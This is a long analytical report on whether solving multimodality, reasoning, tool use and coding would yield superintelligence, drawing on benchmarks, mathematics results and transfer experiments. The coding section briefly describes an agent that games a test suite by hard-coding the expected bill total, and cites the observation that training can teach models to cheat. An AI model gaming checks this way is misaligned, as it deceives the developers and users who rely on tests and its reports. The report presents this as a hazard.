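# Whether solving multimodality, reasoning, tool use and coding is enough to yield superintelligence

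## What the claim says and what "enough" could mean

Some people think multimodality, reasoning, tool use and coding are enough for superintelligence: once artificial intelligence (AI) can perceive, reason, use tools and write software well enough, machines far more capable than any person will follow without another scientific breakthrough. Others think something else is needed, such as the ability to keep learning after training, or that getting from human-level to superhuman ability is harder than it looks. Investors have begun to back the first view. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes labs and funders organising around the possibility that AI is starting to improve itself. One example it gives is Recursive Superintelligence, Richard Socher's company, whose backers have put in hundreds of millions of dollars for work on AI that improves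 itself.

The systems in question are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to work as assistants. Multimodality is the ability to take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text, images, audio, video and the contents of a computer screen. Reasoning has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Developers train a reasoning model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Tool use is calling outside programs, such as a search engine, a browser or a code interpreter, and acting on what they return. Coding is writing, testing and repairing software. Developers combine all four in agents, which are models that repeatedly act, observe the result and decide what to do next.

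Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Both require breadth, so a program that can only play Go is neither, even if it beats every human.

### How high the bar is

"Far better than the best humans" is vague, and people who have tried to define it set different thresholds. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human brains in nearly all fields, from creative scientific work to wisdom and dealing with other people. He compared it with individual brains and didn't quantify how much smarter it must be.

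*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares the machine with whole organisations instead. It defines an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that works perhaps ten times faster. The paper fixes the date because humans with unlimited time and technology could first build a superintelligence and give it the problem. An AGI, by its definition, only has to match the median human on most cognitive tasks, so the gap between the two is very large. A single ASI can also consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

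A forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), tries to measure the gap. It expresses ability in any field as a number of standard deviations above the median professional, written *s*, and places ASI where

*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)].

An ASI is three times as far above the median as the best human is. If the best person in some field is one in a million, that person is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median and the ASI is about 14.3 above it, a level that fewer than one person in 10^45 would reach by chance. The group applies this standard to 95% of the jobs in the United States that people can do remotely. It also concedes that its model translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, so the definition is more precise than any forecast that uses it.

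Two people could agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree about whether the four capabilities had been enough, because they define superintelligence differently. For example, an AI might equal the best specialist in every field, never exceed them, and run in a million copies. It would fail the AI Futures Project's test, which depends on the quality of the work and not on the number of copies. It would probably fail Bostrom's definition too, because that definition refers to a single intellect. It could well meet the DeepMind standard, provided the copies cooperate well enough to outdo an entire research field.

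### Three readings of "enough"

On the direct reading, a system that has the four capabilities to a high enough degree is already superintelligent. This reading has some merit because current models outdo people in many respects while failing in others. As Genewein and colleagues point out, the first system to reach human level everywhere will therefore already be superhuman at many things. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* similarly suggests that if a machine with enormous knowledge and working memory also gains flexible reasoning, little may separate it from superintelligence.

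But that depends mostly on the "if". Genewein and colleagues include step-by-step reasoning and tool use in their description of the present recipe, and they report a fairly broad consensus that it falls short even of AGI. The missing ingredients they list include near-unlimited working memory, continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after the main training has ended) and robust decision-making in interactive settings. They class these as evolutions of the current approach and reserve the term "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as wholly new architectures. That gives advocates of the claim some support, since an evolution is arguably not a breakthrough, but the list of four is still too short on the direct reading.

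The scale reading requires less of any single system. The four capabilities yield something about as able as a person, and superintelligence comes from running it faster and in very many copies. Bostrom noted that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and that a copied mind starts with everything its predecessors knew. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would not amount to the step from AGI to ASI. They add that more copies do not make any one copy smarter, and they treat how to organise them as a separate problem. The scale reading also assumes that the four capabilities yield AGI, so it does not apply if they fall short.

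On the seed reading, the system only needs to be good at AI research, and its work then supplies whatever else is missing. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the long essay *Situational Awareness* that robotics and most other things can wait, because researchers at AI companies do their work on computers. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate between the researchers Tsvi and Abram, Abram argues more carefully that language models' other skills can lag and catch up later, as long as the models keep improving at the skills that drive AI research.

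The AI Futures Project's milestones help show how much the seed reading requires. An Automated Coder (AC) can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of the research, which also takes research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work, and ASI lies beyond it. Solving coding is enough to reach AC. Reaching SAR also requires research taste, which is not among the four abilities unless it comes with reasoning. In the group's simulations, getting from SAR to ASI sometimes takes months, and sometimes progress stops accelerating until more computing power is available.

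The seed reading is the hardest to refute. Evidence that a model cannot do some ordinary human task counts against the direct reading, but it counts against the seed reading only if AI research depends on that task. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project reasons this way about continual learning. In late 2025 he named it and the amount of data that models need as the two most plausible limitations of current methods, but he doubted that either had to be overcome before AI research could speed up dramatically.

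### What counts as "solved"

The word "solved" is similarly vague. If a system has solved reasoning only when it can learn any new cognitive task about as readily as a capable person, then the premise already includes general competence. With a computer's speed and memory added, the claim is nearly true by definition, and the only hard question left is whether anyone can solve reasoning in that sense.

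If "solved" means scoring as well as experts on the tests that researchers use, people can check whether a skill is solved, and the claim becomes an empirical one that could be false. A model might pass every test because its developers trained it on similar questions, then fail at work that no test covers. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* raised this worry about developers training models in particular skills, such as navigating a browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel noted that people don't practice in advance on every piece of software they might someday need. He argued that such training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

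The dilemma is a good one, but it leaves out a possibility. Rehearsed skills might suffice for AI research in particular, and that research might then produce models that learn on the job. So the answer still depends on what "enough" means.

Tsvi disputes the inference that because AI systems can now perform many tasks they could not perform before, they will soon succeed at truly novel ones. Tsvi thinks a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long search, and that people have few of them so far. Abram granted at the time that language models did badly when asked to prove new theorems. That concession is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-built proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that a model generated in one batch. Tsvi's objection still applies, but more narrowly, to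 the many kinds of work that a computer cannot check the way it can check a proof.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest part of the argument is the seed, a machine that can design better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument doesn't settle the present question, though people often cite it as if it did, because his machine is already superhuman at everything before the explosion begins. Today's seed reading is a stronger claim because it starts the process from a lesser machine. Good thought designers would need to understand more about the human brain,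 or human thought, or both, to build the first ultraintelligent machine.

The idea that the remaining work is mostly engineering is much younger. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato. Its paper *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. A columnist at The Next Web (2022) dismissed it as a games console with 600 titles stored on it, arguing that a general intelligence could learn new things without prior training. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, replied on Twitter that "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with smarter memory, more modalities and innovative data, and that solving those problems would deliver AGI. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that Gato mixed flashes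 of brilliance with complete incomprehension. De Freitas's list includes modalities but does not name reasoning, tool use or coding, and his conclusion was about AGI, not superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024 comes closest to the modern claim. He called the remaining work "unhobbling", because obvious handicaps kept models from using their raw ability, like a person who must answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. His three remedies were for models to absorb the background of a job as a new employee does, to think for the equivalent of months rather than minutes, and to operate a computer as people do, which he expected multimodal models to make possible. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker", probably by the end of 2027, and automated AI research would then drive further progress. The second and third remedies clearly cover reasoning,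 tool use and multimodality, and coding is much of what the worker does. The first remedy adds a fifth capability, learning on the job, though Aschenbrenner hoped that very long inputs could substitute for it. He also acknowledged that training data might run out or that unhobbling might get no further than expert chatbots.

In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, named mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language as three bets on the way to AGI. He liked mathematics and code because, like Go, they are closed systems with checkable answers, in which a machine can teach itself to a high level. He was less sure about multimodality, which he said "might also be a requirement for AGI", along with engagement with the real human world.

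All of these statements predate 2025, and Liang, at least, appears to have changed his view since. According to an account of a leaked 2026 investor meeting relayed by TechNode, he described a path from step-by-step reasoning to agents, then continual learning, and eventually a body in the physical world. If the account is right, the head of a leading developer places the four capabilities in the first half of that path.

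### Whether sight is needed at all

According to the same account, Liang regards video generation and world models (systems that simulate how an environment behaves) as useful products but not central to intelligence. This raises the question of whether sight is necessary for superintelligence, which is separate from whether the four capabilities are sufficient. If a text-only system could reach superintelligence, sight would be unnecessary, but the four capabilities could still be enough. Showing that sight is necessary would not, by itself, show that combining it with the other three is enough.

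The direct reading requires sight almost by definition, because an AI that is far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks has to be better at the visual ones, such as reading a scan or judging a design. The seed reading requires sight only as far as AI research does, and much of that research consists of text and code. Automated researchers could then develop sight later.

### The steps the claim needs

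Put in plain words, the full argument runs as follows.

1. AI becomes expert at perceiving, reasoning, using tools and coding, in real work as well as on tests.
2. Those skills carry over to other cognitive work, including tasks that nobody trained the system to do.
3. The system stays reliable through long jobs, and it can learn what it needs along the way or manage without doing so.
4. It gets enough practice and feedback from the world to become good at work that no automatic test can grade.
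5. The resulting competence grows into something greater, through many fast copies, through automated AI research, or both.
6. That growth continues past the best humans in virtually every field before scarce computing power, slow experiments or ever harder problems stop it.

The direct reading ends at step 4 and requires more from the earlier steps than the other readings do. The scale reading needs the first four steps to reach only human level, and relies on copies and speed to get from there to superintelligence. The seed reading needs steps 2 to 4 to hold at first only within AI research, so it depends more on the last two steps.

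## How the four capabilities work and how far each is solved

The argument's first step is that AI becomes expert at perceiving, reasoning, using tools and coding. A small job can require all four. For example, a customer of an online shop sends in a screenshot of a bill that lists two items at £20 and £15, a 10% discount and a total of £28.35. The total should be £31.50, so the shop asks an AI agent to find and fix the fault in its software.

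### Reading the screenshot

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and does all its computing on those lists. To let it handle pictures, developers add an encoder, a second network that divides an image into small squares and turns each square into the same kind of list. With squares 16 pixels wide, a screenshot of 1,024 by 768 pixels becomes 64 × 48 = 3,072 squares. Developers handle sound similarly, by dividing it into short slices of time. The model then processes the picture, sound and words as a single sequence. Its output is usually text, though some models also produce tokens that another program turns into images or speech.

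The total on the bill may be only ten pixels tall, and many systems shrink large images before encoding them. If the model misreads 28.35 as 28.85, it will look for the wrong fault however well it reasons afterwards. *Octopus* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that models that answer directly from an image take it in once, at the start, and then reason mainly in words, which limits them on tasks that need fine visual detail. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that screenshots and diagrams are also harder for models than photographs of natural scenes.

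### Working out what went wrong

If the model reads the bill correctly, it might reason that the items cost £35 together, 10% off makes £31.50, and another 10% off makes £28.35, so the software has probably subtracted the discount twice. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a longer chain lets the model use more computation on the problem. Developers often let the user choose how much computation the model uses.

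Models learn to write useful steps through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which is training that rewards a model when an automatic test confirms its answer. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, describe a small example. They took an open model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained it on 53,000 worked solutions. Then they had it practise on 30,000 problems and rewarded it when its final answer was correct, using a larger model as the marker. Their method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same problem several times and gives each attempt a score:

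advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore kept only problems that the model solved on some attempts and missed on others.

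The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the same reward as one that reasons well. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that found high accuracy alongside logically flawed steps.

### Looking inside the software

A single discount of 19% would also give £28.35, so the model can't be sure from the arithmetic alone. It needs tools to read the shop's code, which isn't in the screenshot.

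The Octopus system is a clear example of the loop. At each turn the model receives the question, the evidence gathered so far and its own earlier steps. It writes a new step of reasoning, names the kind of ability that the next part of the problem requires, and writes a call to a suitable tool. The model produces only the text of the call. An ordinary program outside the model runs the tool and adds the output to the evidence. If *E* is the evidence and *o* is what the tool returns at turn *i*, then

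*E*(*i*) = *E*(*i* − 1) ∪ {*o*(*i*)},

and the next turn starts from the enlarged evidence. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer or runs out of turns.

For the bill, the model might search the shop's files for the word "discount". The search finds it in the basket code and the billing code, each of which subtracts 10%, and this rules out the 19% discount.

Tool calls can also add no information. In a case that Guo and colleagues describe, an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a photograph wrote a program that reopened the photograph without enlarging or changing it, and then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on the first try.

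### Repairing the code

A coding agent runs the same loop with an editor and a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should. The agent deletes the subtraction in the billing code and runs the tests. One fails because telephone orders never pass through the basket and got their only discount at billing. The agent reads the error message, puts the line back with a condition that skips it for basket orders, and runs the tests again, and they all pass. The agent can then open the bill in a browser, take a new screenshot and read the total.

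The agent could correct itself because somebody had written a test for telephone orders. Without that test, the first repair would have passed and every telephone customer would have lost the discount. An agent can also pass the tests without repairing anything, for instance by making the program print £31.50 for this particular bill. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, lists a similar problem among the hazards of letting AI build AI. He notes that cheating is sometimes a model's best way to succeed in a training exercise, in which case the training teaches it to cheat.

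### Where reasoning stands: mathematics

Reasoning has made the most striking progress, and the best evidence comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem a language model had resolved, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

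On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is progress on roughly 9% of the problems. Most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

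These were open research problems, so solving nine per cent of them is a better result than it sounds. An earlier effort gives some idea of how much has changed. In spring 2026, Clark described a team that had tried a Gemini model on around 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which the team considered interesting. The two sets of problems differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

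The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved on 20 November. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

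Mathematicians verified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written programs then checked the logic, and two of them come with a proof that they can't accept a false argument, provided standard set theory is sound.

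The proof is correct, but nobody yet understands it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. This affects what we can conclude from the result about AI reasoning. In the spring, Clark still thought that AI could not invent radically new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof of the hypothesis would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Tao was right, the proof contains one or the other, but Williams reports that it is too long and rough to tell yet how useful its new ideas are elsewhere.

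Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the November Riemann proof shows what an expert and a model can do together. The October manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do with little help, though the problems were mostly less famous.

### Where reasoning stands: unfamiliar puzzles

Mathematics has a huge literature for a model to learn from, whereas the ARC-AGI tests, from the ARC Prize foundation, are meant to measure how well a system handles puzzles it has never seen. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four competition teams passed 85% this year. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

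ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, discover what counts as winning, and plan. People can solve all of them. A model's score depends heavily on the program that connects it to the game. In the standard setup the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these scores for one model at different levels of reasoning effort:

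| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one.

OpenAI had seen the same effect in July. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but did badly at these games. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup.

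People playing these games remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them. The standard setup is still informative because it tests whether a model can write notes good enough to work from later. Raising Astra's effort from medium to maximum increased its standard score by 24 points but barely changed its adapted score. This suggests that in the standard setup, the model spent much of the extra effort repeating earlier reasoning.

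Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It did so by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, with a shorthand it devised for the state of play. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed this approach, as he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that success on ARC-AGI does not prove that a system is an AGI.

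### Where coding and tool use stand

SWE-Bench is a widely used coding test made up of real bugs and requests from software projects. When it appeared in late 2023, the best model resolved about 2% of them. Clark reports that Claude Mythos Preview resolved 93.9% by the spring of 2026. CORE-Bench tests coding and tool use together. The agent has to install what a research paper's code needs, run the code and answer questions about the output. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, when one of the test's creators declared it solved. Progress is less complete on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, where the top score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

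The Riemann proof is in a sense the largest coding result, since Williams estimates that it is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. But it is an unusual program, because nobody has to use it or adapt it to a customer's changing wishes.

Operating a computer through its screen, as an office worker does, depends on vision as well as code. In October 2025 Khoja and Hiscott found GPT-5 much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics but slower at some of these on-screen tasks. Models have since become able to play ordinary video games for long stretches, and GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed.

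An agent with tools can score well without the tools being the reason. Guo and colleagues tested this on two open multimodal agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to crop, enlarge or measure images. They ran each agent normally, then with instructions not to use tools, and compared both runs with the model described above, which was trained on similar problems without any tool calls. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two toolless versions. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

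Of the questions on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it answered 9.3% correctly only with tools and 9.4% correctly only without them, so the tools barely changed its overall accuracy on those questions.

These models are small by current standards, and the questions were about pictures the model could already see, so the study shows little about the value of tools in general. A tool helps most when it supplies information the model lacks. In the case of the bill, reasoning about the screenshot could not have revealed what was in the shop's files. The study does show that an agent can learn the habit of calling tools without learning when a call is useful.

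### Where vision stands

Vision looked like the weakest of the four capabilities in October 2025, when Khoja and Hiscott collected comparisons between models and people. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for how a space is laid out, GPT-5 scored 59.7%, up from its predecessor's 38.8% but below the human average. The best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which tests whether they can tell if the events in a video are physically possible.

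Those scores are more than a year old. Models had gained 27 points on SPACE in fifteen months, so they may well have closed the remaining 18-point gap since. There is no similar trend to extrapolate from the near-chance result on IntPhys 2.

Some apparent failures of reasoning are failures to read images correctly. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes, top models did worse than most people when they saw the images. When they received the same problems as written descriptions, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. This is fairly encouraging for the claim about superintelligence, because it means the models could already do the reasoning once they had the right input. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gap between the image and text scores.

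Tools can partly make up for a model's weakness on visual tasks. The Octopus paper reports that GPT-4o averaged 59.4% on fourteen visual tasks, and that the best of several earlier toolkits raised this to 68.9%. But asking the model to reason step by step without tools raised its average to 62.0%, slightly above its score with one of the toolkits.

### Why checkable work leads

A computer can often check the answer to a maths or coding problem quickly and cheaply, which is harder to do for a judgement about a photograph. This helps during training, since reinforcement learning needs millions of marked answers and no company could pay experts to mark them all. Clark says AI has become useful at writing kernels, the low-level programs that run AI models on chips, partly because success is so easy to verify.

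It helps again when the model is at work. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, attempts are independent, and a checker recognises success, then the chance of getting a right answer from *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt is right, is 5%, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts is right is about 92%. Without a checker, the user has fifty answers, perhaps two or three of them right, and no way to tell which. Real attempts are not independent, because a model's misinterpretation of a problem tends to recur in every attempt, so the true gain is smaller.

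The October release depended on the same asymmetry. A 9% success rate is valuable when computers and mathematicians can separate the good proofs from the bad. It would be worthless in a consultant, because the client would have to follow all the advice to find out which 9% was good.

However, what counts as checkable can change. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, and *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By October the company was publishing many of its proofs in Lean. Human work can take much longer to check. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, and mathematicians were still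 working through it days after the machine-checked proof had passed.

Better checkers may therefore extend progress to more fields, but it is hard to imagine a checker for every field. Williams says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Marcus similarly expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

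### What a saturated test shows

Researchers call a test saturated when the best scores are too close to the maximum to separate good systems from better ones, as with SWE-Bench. The real maximum is often below 100% because tests contain mistakes. Clark mentions that about 6% of the labels in part of ImageNet, a collection of pictures, are wrong or ambiguous. A model that scores 94% on a test with that many errors may already have reached the real maximum.

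Benchmark saturation is evidence of progress. Clark says that most of the people he meets at the leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI systems, as we would expect if rising SWE-Bench scores reflected a useful skill.

A high benchmark score is weaker evidence that anyone has solved the underlying capability. In SWE-Bench, somebody has already described each fault, and a test can confirm the repair. A programmer's job also includes deciding what to build and noticing faults that no test covers, like the one with the telephone orders. Chen's winning entry came from a contest devoted to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and a system can reach 91% on them without being able to write a letter.

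Small changes to a test can also show that a score depended on the test's format. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic. A person would hardly have noticed the difference, but the models' performance dropped sharply.

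## Whether skill in code and reasoning carries over to other work

The second step of the argument is that skill at perceiving, reasoning, using tools and coding carries over to other cognitive work. The best defence of this step starts from what people do at a computer. A wedding planner reads emails and contracts, looks at photographs of venues, works out what fits the budget, updates a spreadsheet and writes instructions to the caterers. Each of these tasks is a form of perceiving, reasoning, using a tool or writing instructions. The same is true of the tasks of an accountant or a manager who runs a team by video call. If a machine is expert at all four, it is hard to see what a fifth capability would add.

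Coding strengthens the argument because an agent that can program can make its own tools. If it has no software for comparing venue quotes, it can write some, and it can use a search engine to fill many gaps in its knowledge. This is roughly why Aschenbrenner expected one "drop-in remote worker" rather than a separate product for each profession.

The weak point in the argument is the inference that a system able to do each step of a job can do the whole job. Most adults can read, type, make phone calls and follow an argument, and those tasks fill most of a barrister's day. Most adults would still lose the case, because they don't know which documents matter or when to settle. Similarly, a wedding planner has to notice, without being asked, that the bride's divorced parents should not share a table.

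A defender can fairly reply that noticing and choosing are forms of reasoning. "Reasoning" then includes judgement about clients, courts and families, while the evidence that models reason very well comes mostly from mathematics and puzzles. The argument therefore depends on transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

### One ability or many

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes two worlds we might be in. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises that ability improves the model at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because customers want many skills and developers work on each one.

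In the history of AI, skill at one task has sometimes carried over to others and sometimes not. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

The idea of a single ability comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the scores have in common the general factor, or *g*. According to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), the average correlation between people's scores on different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

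AI models show the same pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated 39 models like people taking an intelligence test and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. That small drop is the best statistical evidence for the deep world, because a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

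Epoch AI also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. That sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

But correlation can't tell the two worlds apart. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Release date may do for models what age does for children. Suppose that a model's scores on two tests are

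*X* = *T* + *U* and *Y* = *T* + *V*,

where *T* depends only on when its developer released it, and *U* and *V* are unrelated to *T* and to each other and vary equally. Then

correlation(*X*, *Y*) = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*U*)).

If release date accounts for 73% of the variation on each test, the correlation between them is 0.73, even if training on one skill does not improve the other. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. For the same reason, little can be concluded from the correlations being higher for models than for people.

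After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a weaker second component that separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents, which had not also made its models at the time exceptional at mathematics.

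More recent models diverge in similar ways. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If there were only one ability, one of these models would lead on both, apart from noise. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. This counts against the view that skill at coding is what improves performance in other fields.

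### Training on one subject and testing on another

Experiments can settle what correlations can't. Researchers take a model, train it on one subject, and test it on others before and after.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried those gains over to other work. To find out why, the researchers trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Some copies learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and another learned through reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores in per cent, and its middle column is for the copy that imitated the larger model's long reasoning.

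| Type of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both taught the model mathematics, but imitation damaged its ordinary abilities, while reinforcement learning slightly improved them. This is probably because a model in reinforcement learning works from its own attempts, so training changes it less. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly altered the model's use of logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also altered many words unrelated to the problem. A habit of connecting and questioning steps may therefore be what carries over to other work.

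The 21-point gain in other reasoning overstates the improvement, though. Most of it comes from a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The imitating copies improved by a similar amount on that test, so the base model may simply have been bad at answering in the required format. Without that test, the average gain is about ten points. The score on medical questions rose by less than three points.

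*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on 16 benchmarks. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in others. Results varied widely between models. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points at coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same series gained about 25 points at coding and 24 elsewhere.

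In a controlled version, they trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 problems each: one on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions from other fields that needed specialist knowledge. None improved significantly across the subjects outside its own training. Training on mathematics did help with code, but neither mathematics nor code training helped with law, finance or medicine. Oddly, training on the knowledge questions improved performance on mathematics but not on other knowledge questions.

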